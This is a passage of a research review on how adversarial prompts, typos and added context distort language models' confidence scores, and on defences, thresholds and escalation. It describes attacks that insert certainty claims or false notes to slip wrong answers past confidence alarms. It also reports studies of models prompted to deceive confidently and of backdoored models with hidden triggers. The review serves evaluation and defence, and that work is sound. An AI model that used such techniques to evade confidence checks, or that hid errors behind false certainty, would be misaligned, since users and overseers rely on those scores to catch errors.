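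Obadinma and Zhu report that their attacks caused notable underconfidence. That can't be true of this case, and it may not be true of other cases where many answers changed but confidence hardly moved.

Edits designed to cause wrong answers, rather than to change confidence, had a similar effect. On a set of film reviews that other researchers had altered to mislead language models, GPT-3.5's accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell from 100% to 86.3% with the direct method, while its average confidence fell only from 92.7% to 90.4%. The model therefore went from underconfident to overconfident.

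The team also deleted words from questions one at a time, starting with those that affected confidence most. Even with most of the question gone, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value. The answers changed more often as more words were deleted, so the models were responding to the loss of information, but their stated confidence didn't reflect it. This stability is a fault, because a model should be much less sure of its answer when most of the question is missing.

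Having the model give its answer and its confidence in separate steps helped little, and asking for confidence in words, from "completely certain" downwards, didn't make the scores noticeably harder to attack.

### Added text that works on many queries

An attacker has to find edits separately for each question. An attacker with access to the system prompt can more easily add a short piece of text that lowers confidence on any question that follows. Obadinma and Zhu tested two kinds of text, a string of 20 unconnected words and a natural-sounding sentence. They selected both using one set of questions and measured their effect on others. As a control, they also added 20 random words related to confidence.

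| Text added to the system prompt | Llama-3-8B: drop in confidence (points) | Llama-3-8B: right answers changed (%) | GPT-3.5: drop in confidence (points) | GPT-3.5: right answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 | 45.2 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Selected words | 10.3 | 55.9 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| Selected sentence | 3.4 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

*Averages over three datasets and four methods, from Obadinma and Zhu.*

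In the control, random words barely changed confidence on average, while selected words lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10 points and a selected sentence lowered GPT-3.5's by nearly 7. Selection therefore matters for confidence, but it explains few of the changed answers, since random words changed almost as many answers as selected words did.

The selected sentence comes closest to lowering a model's confidence without changing its answers. It changed GPT-3.5's stated confidence on 69% of queries but altered only 6.5% of its right answers. With the multi-step method on StrategyQA, average confidence fell by 16.7 points, and 5.1% of right answers changed. Under this attack, a system that sends low-confidence answers to a human would send many more right ones, which wastes time and may teach people to ignore the warnings.

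The paper's headline figures are that average confidence drops by up to 30% and that up to 100% of originally right answers change. Both come from the same test, in which Llama-3-8B answered TruthfulQA questions using chain-of-thought with the selected words in its system prompt. The exact drop in average confidence was 29.5 points.

The 100% figure is weak evidence, because the printed percentages imply that only 11 of the 200 answers were right to begin with, while random guessing among four options would give about 50. Random words changed 9 of the 11, though they lowered average confidence by only 1.3 points. In the separate run for the selected sentence, the same model, dataset and method seem to have produced about 151 right answers, and the sentence changed 2 of them. A difference that large suggests a fault in how the software read or graded the answers in the first run. Most of the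 other 100% figures in the paper also come from Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA.

The 30% figure also isn't the largest drop in the paper. Editing words in the system prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence on StrategyQA with chain-of-thought from 92.4% to 51.8%. No system prompt edit lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by as much as 6 points.

Edits to the system prompt generally did more damage than edits to the query. With the direct and chain-of-thought methods, word changes lowered average confidence by 11.2 points in the system prompt, 9.0 in a worked example and about 5 in the query. One likely reason is that the system prompt contained the instructions for stating confidence, and garbling them could change the stated confidence without changing how the model understood the question. Typos in worked examples lowered confidence by only 1.3 points on average.

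Malformed responses may account for some of the damage. When the software found no answer in a response, it recorded "none of the above", and when it found no confidence score, it recorded that of a random guess, such as 25% for four options. The team describes such cases as rare, but edits to the instructions could well make them more common.

### Asking for a different number

Openly asking for a low confidence score changed models' confidence far more than most of the hidden attacks did. When Obadinma and Zhu added this request to the query, average confidence under the direct method fell from about 94% to 32% for GPT-3.5 and from about 87% to 26% for Llama-3-8B. The request also changed 15% of GPT-3.5's correct answers and 25% of Llama-3-8B's. When they put the request in the system prompt instead, GPT-3.5's confidence fell only to 66%.

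Requests for high confidence had much smaller effects with the direct method, raising the average by 8.8 points for Llama-3-8B and 0.7 for GPT-3.5, mostly because the scores were already near the top of the scale. GPT-3.5's multi-step confidence started lower, and an instruction to be completely confident raised it from about 69% to 97%.

The team focused on lowering confidence for this reason, so their results offer limited evidence about the confidence-boosting prompt, which the Bakman study tested on scores with more room to rise. An attacker who wants false confidence may not need to raise the score. If a model normally states 90% confidence, the attacker only needs to make it replace a right answer with a wrong one at the same 90%.

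### Why the defences mostly failed

Obadinma and Zhu tried to protect Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 from the selected sentence with defenses designed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. Two methods rewrite the input: one paraphrases the prompt, and the other, SmoothLLM, makes several slightly altered copies and combines the responses. Both are meant to weaken harmful text by changing its exact wording.

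Rewriting often did more harm than the attack. On MedMCQA with the direct method, the selected sentence lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by less than 1 point, but after paraphrasing, the average was 34.5 points below its original level. Rewriting also changed the scores when there was no attack. Paraphrasing raised average confidence on StrategyQA by 24.8 points with the direct method, and SmoothLLM changed the confidence on 71.5% to 100% of queries, depending on the dataset and method.

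A defence that changes the wording will also change any score that depends on that wording. This makes uncertainty scores harder to defend than jailbreaks are to block. A jailbreak defence succeeds if the model refuses a harmful request, and the exact words of the refusal hardly matter, but a defence for uncertainty scores also has to keep the scores accurate.

The other two defences were a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability and a filtering tool called LLM-Guard. In most settings, both let through the majority of the prompts that had lowered confidence. Natural-sounding sentences are hard for such filters to catch, though a string of unconnected words might be easier. The tests did not cover several other defences, such as correcting typos before scoring or comparing confidence with and without the untrusted text. The attack tested lowered Llama-3-8B's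 confidence by only 3.4 points on average, so even a good defence had little to correct.

### Newer models and false certainty

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, tested whether newer systems show low confidence when an attack changes their answer. Each system had to classify news articles as world news, sport, business or science and technology. The attacker added text that named a wrong topic. The uncertainty score was one minus the probability of the topic the system chose. The team used commercial interfaces to run the classification service gpt-6-luna and the general language models Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, and ran two smaller models locally.

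For four of the five systems, confidence was usually lower after a successful attack. In this study, AUROC is the probability that a manipulated answer has lower confidence than the answer to an unaltered article. It was between 0.86 and 0.90 for those four systems and 0.55, hardly better than chance, for the fifth.

The team then set a threshold so that at most 5% of 100 separate, unaltered articles would trigger an alarm. For the three commercial systems, this threshold was a probability between 0.62 and 0.70. In one example, gpt-6-luna classified a sports article correctly with a probability that rounds to 1.00. After the attacker added a false note about the article's category, the model chose world news with a probability of 0.80. This is lower than the probability of the original answer, as it should be, but still well above the threshold, so it would not trigger an alarm.

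| System | False note: answers changed (%) | False note: changed answers missed (%) | With a claim of certainty: answers changed (%) | With a claim of certainty: changed answers missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60 | 67 | 99 | 99 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

*"Changed" means changed to the attacker's topic; "missed" means that no alarm was triggered. From Yao and colleagues.*

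The second attack added one handwritten sentence stating that the label was certain and requesting full probability. The threshold then missed almost every changed answer. AUROC was still between 0.70 and 0.79, because most answers to unaltered articles had even higher confidence. A test that reported only AUROC would have made the score look useful despite this failure.

Even when the sentence only stated that the label was certain, without asking for a particular probability, it raised the share of missed answers to between 67% and 92%. Checking with another of the commercial systems did not help, because it chose the same wrong topic in 99–100% of cases when given the same altered article.

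The shares missed with the plain false note are rough estimates, with 95% intervals that reach as low as 21% and as high as 100%, partly because the threshold depends on the few articles, out of 100, with the lowest confidence scores. The near-total failure with the added claim of certainty is much clearer, but it may overstate the danger to a well-designed product, because none of the prompts told the models to ignore instructions inside the article.

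Topic classification also differs from answering open questions, and the study tested option probabilities rather than agreement among samples. On a harder task with four easily confused categories, confidence scores often failed even to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROC between 0.44 and 0.75 across the five systems.

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies short word sequences associated with overconfidence. Adding them to prompts increased overconfidence in several models, including ones that reason at length. Suppressing them improved calibration in most models.

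### When unusual prompts improve calibration

Jailbreak-style changes to a prompt can also make confidence scores more accurate. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, made such changes to harmless questions. They tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and measured self-consistency across several altered versions of each question. The changes altered the form of the question and were not chosen to mislead the model.

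They start from the idea that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, makes its answers too uniform. In their model of this training, the probability of a line of reasoning $t$ for a question $x$ is

$$\pi_\beta(t \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,t)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. When $\beta$ is small, even a slightly higher reward makes one line of reasoning much more likely, so repeated samples agree even when the answer is wrong. Biéchy and colleagues argue that an unusual prompt can act like a larger $\beta$. The samples then vary more, and confidence falls. If the model was overconfident and its most common answer stays the same, a moderate fall brings confidence closer to accuracy.

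Averaged over the four models and three datasets, the paper's best method reduced ECE by 15.8% compared with repeatedly sampling the unaltered question, while the best existing method tested reduced it by 3.1%. These reductions are relative, so a 15.8% reduction would lower an ECE of 10% to about 8.4%. Answers and reasoning became more varied in the experiments, as expected from the theory, though other effects of a strange prompt could also cause this.

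Lowering a model's confidence does not always distort its scores. If a model is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, text that lowers every score by 10 points without changing any answers halves the gap between confidence and accuracy. The same text would worsen calibration for a model whose confidence was already too low.

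## Why do adversarial prompts do more harm than typos or neutral history?

Adversarial prompts probably do more harm because attackers choose them for their effect, because they change how certain the model sounds, and because they can raise confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. Experiments have directly measured the effect of choosing prompts this way, at least on stated confidence. The evidence for the second reason is good but mostly indirect. The third is an inference from uncertainty estimates becoming worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, since Bakman and colleagues did not report how much confidence changed for each group.

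### Average harm and chosen harm

A test with random typos measures the average effect of an edit, while a test with a prompt chosen to do harm measures something closer to the worst effect. The two can differ greatly even for edits of the same kind. Suppose the shifts in a model's confidence from random edits follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The most damaging of 25 such edits would then lower confidence by about 10 points on average.

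Most random typos have little effect, but a search can find the more harmful ones. On StrategyQA, the typos that Obadinma and Zhu selected cut GPT-3.5's multi-step confidence by about 30 points on average, though those questions could also contain more typos.

Obadinma and Zhu provide a cleaner comparison, because they added both random and selected words to the system prompt and tested them on the same models and questions. Random words changed Llama-3-8B's stated confidence on 58% of queries, not far below the 66% for selected words. But the changes from random words were small or cancelled out, so average confidence barely fell. On StrategyQA with the direct method, random words even raised the average by 6.3 points. This suggests that a model's confidence is easy to disturb, and that searching for words mainly makes the changes go in a consistent direction.

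A search may also have little effect on what it doesn't measure. For instance, film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers lowered average stated confidence by at most 5%. In the Bakman study, the tuner got feedback on the scores after each round, so it probably found more damaging prompts than it would have with 15 independent guesses.

Selection can't be the whole explanation, though. For GPT-3.5, words selected by a search had little more effect than random ones. People also wrote some damaging prompts by hand, without a search, including the boosting prompt for Llama-3-8B and the claim of certainty that got almost every manipulated answer past the threshold in the topic-classification tests by Yao and colleagues. These writers had no feedback from the scores, but they knew what they wanted to affect, which suggests that the content of the text matters too.

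### Changing how certain the model sounds

A typo can make the question harder to read. If it has any effect, it often makes the model less sure of its answer, and in the French benchmark average confidence fell by about as much as accuracy did. A boosting prompt leaves the question readable and adds no information about the answer. It only tells the model how to sound, and several scores don't separate a confident style from real knowledge.

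Stated confidence is the simplest case because the model writes the number as part of its response. Openly asking for low confidence lowered the number far more than most hidden edits did, and it required no search.

Token probabilities can change in a less obvious way. The usual score averages over all the words of an answer, including words that only set the tone. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital, as a single token with probability 0.5. Its length-normalised confidence is 0.5. Now suppose a prompt demands emphatic language, and the model writes "It is undoubtedly Sydney", giving each of the three extra tokens a probability of 0.98 because the prompt calls for such words. The confidence becomes

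$$\left(0.98^3 \times 0.5\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.83.$$

The model gives the city no higher a probability than before, but the predictable words have raised the average. This example is hypothetical, and the real effect depends on how a model phrases its answers. It is consistent with the finding that probability-based scores degraded most on GPT-4o-mini, whose prompt asked for emphatic language. MARS gives little weight to words that don't help answer the question, so it should be affected less than the plain average. Comparing the two on the same answers would test this idea.

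Internal-state scores may have a similar weakness. SAPLMA uses the activations at the last token of the answer, and an answer that ends in "without any doubt" ends on a different kind of token from the answers in its classifier's training data. It is unclear whether this matters in practice.

Neutral history contains no instruction about certainty. Three solved mathematics problems show the model a format, which may help. If every answer follows the same pattern, differences in token probability depend less on phrasing and more on the mathematics. This might explain why similar history improved probability-based scores on GSM8K. The scores became much less reliable when the earlier turns included a user disputing the answer, so history alone does not produce the benefit.

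Bakman and colleagues measured only how much the boosting prompt worsened ranking, so they couldn't confirm how it did so. A direct test would compute the probabilities of answers the model has already written, with and without the boosting text. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for conversations in which a user pushed back. For Llama-3.1-8B, scoring the later answers against the original question alone removed most of the added calibration error. This supports the idea that surrounding text can distort a score directly, not just by changing the answer, although a user's objection differs from an instruction to sound certain.

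### When a boost changes the ranking

Sounding more certain doesn't by itself damage ranking. Changing only the confidence levels in the four-answer example from the start of this report shows why.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Mean confidence | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| Even boost | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.8125 | 1 | 1 |
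| Uneven boost | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

The even boost moves every confidence halfway to 1. Like the similar boost in the earlier version of this example, it makes calibration much worse but leaves the confidences in the same order.

The uneven boost moves the right answers' scores halfway to 1 and the wrong answers' scores about four fifths of the way. The right answer at 0.95 still ranks above both wrong answers, but the one at 0.85 now ranks below both. Two of the four pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random scores.

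The calculation for PRR starts with all four answers, at an accuracy of 1/2. The first answer to go is the right one at 0.85, which leaves one right answer out of three. Dropping the wrong answer at 0.88 leaves one out of two, and dropping the one at 0.92 leaves only a right answer. These accuracies add up to 2.33. Random dropping would give 2 and perfect dropping 3.17, so

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{2.33 - 2}{3.17 - 2} \approx 0.29.$$

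The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) stays above zero even though AUROC is at chance, because the most confident answer is correct and remains in the set at every step as less confident answers are rejected.

More generally, a wrong answer overtakes a right one only if its confidence rises by more than the right answer's does, and the difference exceeds the original gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{wrong}} - \Delta_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{wrong}}.$$

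Here $c$ is the confidence before the boost and $\Delta$ is the change. A prompt that adds the same amount to every score never satisfies this condition.

A boosting prompt is likely to affect some answers more than others. If a model hedges only when it is unsure, telling it not to hesitate mostly changes its doubtful answers. These are more often wrong, so the prompt removes some of the evidence that distinguished them from answers the model knows well. Emphatic wording could have the same effect on token probabilities. If the model surrounds the wrong answer "Sydney" with nine predictable words instead of three, the confidence of that answer rises to about 0.92, higher than that of a right answer consisting of one token with probability 0.9. If the right answer gets the same nine words, its confidence rises to 0.97 and it ranks higher again. In this example, emphasis therefore damages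 the ranking only if the model adds more of it to wrong answers.

Ranking can also get worse without any such bias. If a prompt makes the model state 100% confidence for every answer, right and wrong answers tie, and AUROC falls to 0.5 because ties count as half. Random shifts also lower AUROC. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width and AUROC is 0.80, adding independent noise with the same spread as each curve lowers it to about 0.72.

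Most random typos move the score very little, so they tend to do little damage to the ranking even though they differ from question to question. Their noise may also partly replace noise from the original wording, as with paraphrases. When a typo does cause a wrong answer, the model was often already unsure. A boosting prompt is the same for every question and would not change the ranking if it shifted every score equally. Neutral history can shift average confidence by many points, but the ranking holds up if right and wrong answers shift by similar amounts.

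The prompt search in the Bakman study favoured prompts that changed some scores more than others. It would not have selected a prompt that raised all scores equally, even though such a prompt could make a fixed threshold useless. A prompt written only to raise confidence might therefore damage ranking less and calibration more.

The fall in PRR doesn't prove that the prompt raised confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones, because the model also wrote new answers. The direct test suggested above would settle this if it measured the average change in confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

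### Why agreement among samples resists a change of tone

Consistency-based scores were more robust to the boosting prompt, probably because they compare the meanings of the answers and don't use the probability of each word. Suppose four of five samples name Canberra and one names Sydney, and two answers have similarity 1 if they name the same city and 0 otherwise. Each Canberra answer disagrees with one of the four others, so its uncertainty is 0.25. If a boosting prompt makes the model write "It is unquestionably Canberra" and "It is unquestionably Sydney" in the same proportions, the uncertainty is still 0.25.

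A change of tone could still affect the result, because a real language-inference model gives graded similarities. This could happen if only some samples use emphatic words, for example. More seriously, a prompt may change which answers the model gives. If it turns all five samples into "Sydney", their uncertainty falls to 0, and a wrong answer gets the score of a completely reliable one. All the samples share the same boosting text, so anything in it that favours a wrong answer will push them all towards that answer.

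Models can repeat a wrong answer even without adversarial text. Biéchy and colleagues asked four reasoning models each question ten times and used self-consistency as the confidence score. On SynthPAI, where the models guessed an author's gender from an invented Reddit post, about 60% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers and 65% of GPT-5.6 Luna's had confidence above 0.9, meaning that practically all ten samples gave the same wrong answer. A boosting prompt can't raise agreement much in those cases because it is already near its maximum. A score can therefore look robust to a prompt partly because it was already high for wrong answers.

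In the multi-turn tests by Zhang and colleagues, one challenge from the user also raised the calibration error of self-consistency for all three models. Self-consistency seems to be less affected by changes in tone than by attempts to change the answer.

### Strange prompts that improve calibration

In experiments by Biéchy and colleagues, odd-looking variants of harmless questions improved calibration. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial prompts do harm simply because they look strange, with any odd text making models' scores unreliable because such inputs are rare in training.

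The questions came from SynthPAI and two hard exams, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On average, two of the three variants reduced ECE by 15.8% and 13.8%, while the mildest reduced it by 2.9%. The two stronger variants gave statistically significant improvements in six and seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Luna, the most recent model tested, whose only significant improvement in ECE was from 0.32 to 0.26 on SynthPAI.

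Why would strange text help here when a boosting prompt does harm? The answer is probably the direction of the change. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, ECE is simply

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

All four models were overconfident on the unaltered questions at nearly every confidence level, so lowering their confidence improved calibration as long as their accuracy did not drop.

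A small example illustrates the theory that odd prompts act as if reinforcement learning had used a larger $\beta$. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each before this training, which then rewards the first with 1 and the second with 0. After training, the first answer has a probability of 0.98 with $\beta = 0.25$, 0.88 with $\beta = 0.5$, and 0.73 with $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ grows, the most common answer stays the same, but the samples agree less often. If the model is right on 70% of such questions, the lower probabilities are much closer to its accuracy.

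The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. The two stronger variants increased the entropy of the sampled answers (a measure of how varied they are) by 65% and 48% on average, and the mildest by 12%. Calibration improved most where the answers became most varied, as the theory predicts. But making a question harder to read would also make answers more varied. On SuperGPQA, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in all eight comparisons between a stronger variant and the unaltered question. None of these losses was significant on its own, but the pattern suggests that the odd form made the questions slightly harder.

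ECE can fall even when answers get clearly worse. When DeepSeek-R1-32B reworded SuperGPQA questions before answering them, its answers became far more varied and ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.28, but accuracy dropped from 50% to 29% and the Brier score rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Biéchy and colleagues suspect that the rewording changed or weakened the questions.

The experiment also provides little evidence about ranking, because the team reported neither AUROC nor PRR. For Qwen3-4B on SynthPAI, one variant lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.31, but lower confidence alone can account for that gain, without any improvement in ranking. Accuracy and ECE imply that mean confidence fell from about 0.90 to 0.81. Giving every answer the mean confidence in each case would have improved the Brier score by about as much, from 0.36 to 0.30. The results show that strange text doesn't always harm calibration,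 but it could still harm ranking.

Some strange text does harm calibration. As a check, Biéchy and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in GSM8K problems with random dictionary words. Accuracy fell by only one or two points, but ECE rose from about 0.04 to between 0.17 and 0.25. ECE stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 for the three variants that kept the content intact. With random words, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 94% and an ECE of 0.18. Since 6% of its answers were wrong, overconfidence can explain at most 0.06 of that ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, which is the opposite of the effect a boosting prompt is designed to have.

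## What does this mean for a chatbot that relies on these scores?

A chatbot needs a threshold to act on an uncertainty score, and that threshold can fail even when the scores still rank answers in the same order. Text that raises every confidence value can push wrong answers above a fixed threshold, and a change of subject can alter how many errors the threshold catches. Researchers have proposed several remedies but have tested them mostly on ordinary queries, so an operator needs to test its own chatbot on altered queries.

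### From a score to a decision

When an answer scores below the threshold, the chatbot can add a warning, decline to answer, or escalate the query to a stronger model or a person. With only a warning, the user still sees the wrong answers. Declining withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones. Escalating can avoid both problems, but it costs money or takes someone's time.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes a cascade for education, in which a larger model takes over when a small one is unsure. The small model reads a conversation between a student and an AI proctor, decides whether the student has met a criterion, and states from 0 to 100 how likely its decision is to be correct. Because the student writes part of that conversation, a confident tone in the student's messages might keep a doubtful decision from reaching the larger model.

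Escalation also fails if the next checker makes the same mistake, as a second commercial system almost always did in the topic-classification tests by Yao and colleagues.

In the four-answer example, a chatbot that flags every answer with confidence below 0.62 flags both wrong answers, at 0.60 and 0.30, and accepts both right ones. The even boost raises the wrong answers' confidence to 0.80 and 0.65, so the chatbot accepts them too at the same threshold, although AUROC and PRR are still 1.

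Raising the threshold to 0.82 would catch both boosted errors, but it would also flag the right answer at 0.70 when a query arrives without boosting text. A real chatbot gets both kinds of query and often can't distinguish them. If we pool all eight answers, no threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and AUROC falls to 15/16, or about 0.94. A test that measures ranking separately for each kind of query doesn't detect this overlap.

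### Thresholds on a new subject

Bakman and colleagues tested how well thresholds carry over from one set of questions to another. They set each threshold on 500 labelled answers and tested it on 1,000 others. Their target was recall, the share of wrong answers that the threshold catches. For a target of 80%, they found the threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers in the first set, then measured what share it caught in the second.

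They repeated this for targets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. The average recall error (ARE) is the average distance between the target and the result:

$$\mathrm{ARE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r_i^* \in \mathcal R} |r_i^* - r_i|,$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of targets, $r_i^*$ is one target and $r_i$ is the recall on the test questions. With an ARE of 0.10, an operator who aims to catch 80% of errors might catch 70% or 90%. The worst possible value is 0.5, which results if every threshold catches all the errors or none of them.

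| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Threshold set on NQ | Threshold set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Attention Score | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 |

*ARE for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA test questions, from Bakman and colleagues.*

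Thresholds for P(True) and MARS worked equally well when they came from other trivia questions. When they came from mathematics problems, MARS missed its targets by about 8 percentage points on average and P(True) by about 26. An operator who wanted to catch 70% of errors with P(True) might therefore catch 44% or 96%.

ARE values near 0.03 are about as low as this test allows. Llama-3-8B gets roughly 30% of trivia questions wrong, so each threshold is based on about 150 wrong answers and each test on about 300. With samples of that size, chance alone would produce an ARE of about 0.03.

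Verbalised confidence missed its targets even on the same kind of question, probably because models state only a few different numbers. If 60% of the wrong answers have a stated confidence of exactly 95 and the rest have less, no threshold can catch more than 40% of the errors without catching all of them.

A score that ranks answers well can still have a high ARE. LARS had the highest PRR of the scores with published figures, but its ARE reached 0.395 when the team applied thresholds set on trivia questions to GPT-4o-mini's mathematics answers. This was the worst result in the experiment, even though LARS was trained on examples from both datasets.

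A low ARE doesn't guarantee good ranking either. Attention Score had the lowest ARE in the table with trivia thresholds, although it hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. Even random scores can hit the target, because flagging 80% of all answers at random catches about 80% of the errors, but this also flags about 80% of the right answers, which ARE doesn't measure.

Of the 19 scores, only MARS, semantic entropy and two versions of Eccentricity kept their ARE below 0.10 in every setting. That makes them reasonable first choices for a chatbot that handles many subjects, but the experiment changed only the subject matter, so it doesn't show that their thresholds still work under attack. An operator can correct for a new subject by labelling answers to its own users' questions, but an attacker can write new text after the operator has set the threshold.

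### Averaging several scores

Different scores make different mistakes, so combining them may cancel some of the errors. Bakman and colleagues computed every available score for each answer and used 100 calibration samples to put the scores on a common scale. In the simplest version, they subtracted each score's mean, divided by its standard deviation and averaged the results. They also fitted a linear model to weight the scores. For the version in the table, they first converted each score into an estimated probability that the answer was right.

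| Method | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Average of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Linear model | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

*PRR on unaltered questions, from Bakman and colleagues.*

Averaging raised PRR from 0.77 to 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini on trivia, but it brought no gain in the other three settings. On Llama-3-8B's mathematics answers it did much worse than the best single score, probably because weak scores such as Self-Detection counted as much as strong ones. The linear model matched or beat the best single score in all four settings, but fitting it requires labelling each of the 100 answers as right or wrong. The team combined either all the available scores or all except LARS and SAPLMA, which learn from labelled answers, so it is unclear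 how well two or three scores that take little compute would do together.

All of these queries were unaltered. Averaging should dilute an attack that affects only some of the scores. If a boosting prompt lowers one of two normalised uncertainty scores by 1 and leaves the other unchanged, the average falls by only 0.5. Even with this smaller drop, a threshold set on ordinary queries would catch fewer errors. If the prompt lowers every score by 1, averaging gives no protection.

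### Comparing sensitivity with uncertainty

Hiremath and Hiremath propose a method designed for altered inputs, called Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment (SUA). If small changes to a question easily change a model's answer, the model should also be unsure of that answer. The SUA score measures how far a model falls short of this:

$$\mathrm{SUA}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x'_k)\big) - \lambda H(x).$$

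Here $p(\cdot \mid x)$ contains the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$ are altered copies of the question. $D$ measures how much the probabilities change, and $H$ is their entropy on the original question. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 by default. In one example, a standard model answers a question about the capital of France with a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of only 0.02, which gives an SUA score of 0.32. The chatbot declines to answer if the score is above a threshold.

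Hiremath and Hiremath also train the model to avoid high SUA scores. They penalise wrong answers, differences between the probabilities for a question and for its altered copies, and any SUA score above zero. By default, half of the copies are paraphrases, 30% contain small edits such as synonyms, and 20% come from a search for the edits that change the probabilities most.

In a question-answering test, this training lowered ECE from 0.142 to 0.058, compared with 0.071 for temperature scaling. Accuracy on altered questions rose from 61.8% to 73.1%, and AUROC rose from 0.621 to 0.741. When the system declined the 20% of questions with the worst scores, 85.2% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 78.9% for the standard model and 81.5% for agreement among samples.

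These results are hard to rely on. Hiremath and Hiremath name neither the language model nor the datasets, and they give no margins of error. They also don't say whether they measured ECE and AUROC on altered questions, so the results may not show that calibration improved under alteration. They tested tasks with a limited set of answers, and they note that open-ended text would require new definitions of sensitivity and entropy.

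The paper also claims to guarantee an upper limit on the error rate among the questions the system answers, but the proof has gaps. Limiting the worst case requires the largest change in probabilities over all altered copies, but the proof uses the average change, which is smaller. It also assumes $\lambda H \geq \psi(H)$, where $\psi(H)$ is the least error that an entropy of $H$ implies, and concludes that $-\psi(H) \leq -\lambda H$. Changing the signs should instead give $-\psi(H) \geq -\lambda H$.

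Even without these problems, a chatbot couldn't rely on SUA alone. A question with a sensitivity of 0.3 and an entropy of 0.6 gets a score of −0.3, so the chatbot answers it even though the model is clearly unsure. The SUA paper therefore suggests combining SUA with an ordinary limit on entropy.

A boosting prompt might pass both checks. If every altered copy still contains the demand for certainty, the model may give the same confident answer each time, so both sensitivity and entropy would be low. Leaving the suspicious text out of some copies could reveal its influence, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

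### Scoring the answer in a separate call

Another option is to have the model answer using the full conversation, then score the answer in a new conversation that contains only the question and the answer. This removes earlier arguments, instructions about tone, and any text the chatbot retrieved from the web. It can also remove the label that marks the answer as the model's own.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a model gave its maximum confidence score of 99 on significantly more problems when the prompt contained added context. The experiment didn't measure calibration, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was unjustified.

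Scoring the answer in a separate call doesn't solve every problem. If a user has argued the model into a wrong answer, the call can only give that answer a low score. The answer may also contain emphatic wording that affects its score. If the text that raises the score is part of the user's question, software has to find and remove it, but the defences that rewrote prompts often did more harm than the attack.

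The call may also leave out information the model needs. A follow-up such as "And in winter?" makes no sense on its own. In the guessing games, the earlier turns contained the evidence for the answer, so a right guess would look arbitrary without them. If the task is to classify an article, the article has to stay in the prompt, along with any false note an attacker has added. An operator could first ask the model to write a self-contained version of the question, but that version could repeat the user's false claims.

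After a user challenged the model, scoring its answers against the original question alone helped Llama-3.1-8B much more than Qwen2.5-7B. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.99 when models rated the correctness of code changes in a fresh context, compared with 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response as the code.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) used system prompts that told models to answer falsely. One version of the prompt also told them to report the highest confidence they could justify. Each model rated how likely its answer was to be true (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). In a separate call, the same model saw only the original question and the answer, and rated its belief again.

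The models' belief scores were still low. Prompts about how to deliver an answer raised commitment more easily than belief, so a scoring prompt should be about whether the answer is true rather than how well the model could defend it.

These results may not carry over to ordinary errors, because a model told to answer falsely may still be able to identify the right answer, whereas a model that makes an ordinary error may treat its wrong answer as correct. Asad and colleagues also tested models that had learned to give false answers when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers, which made the errors harder to detect.

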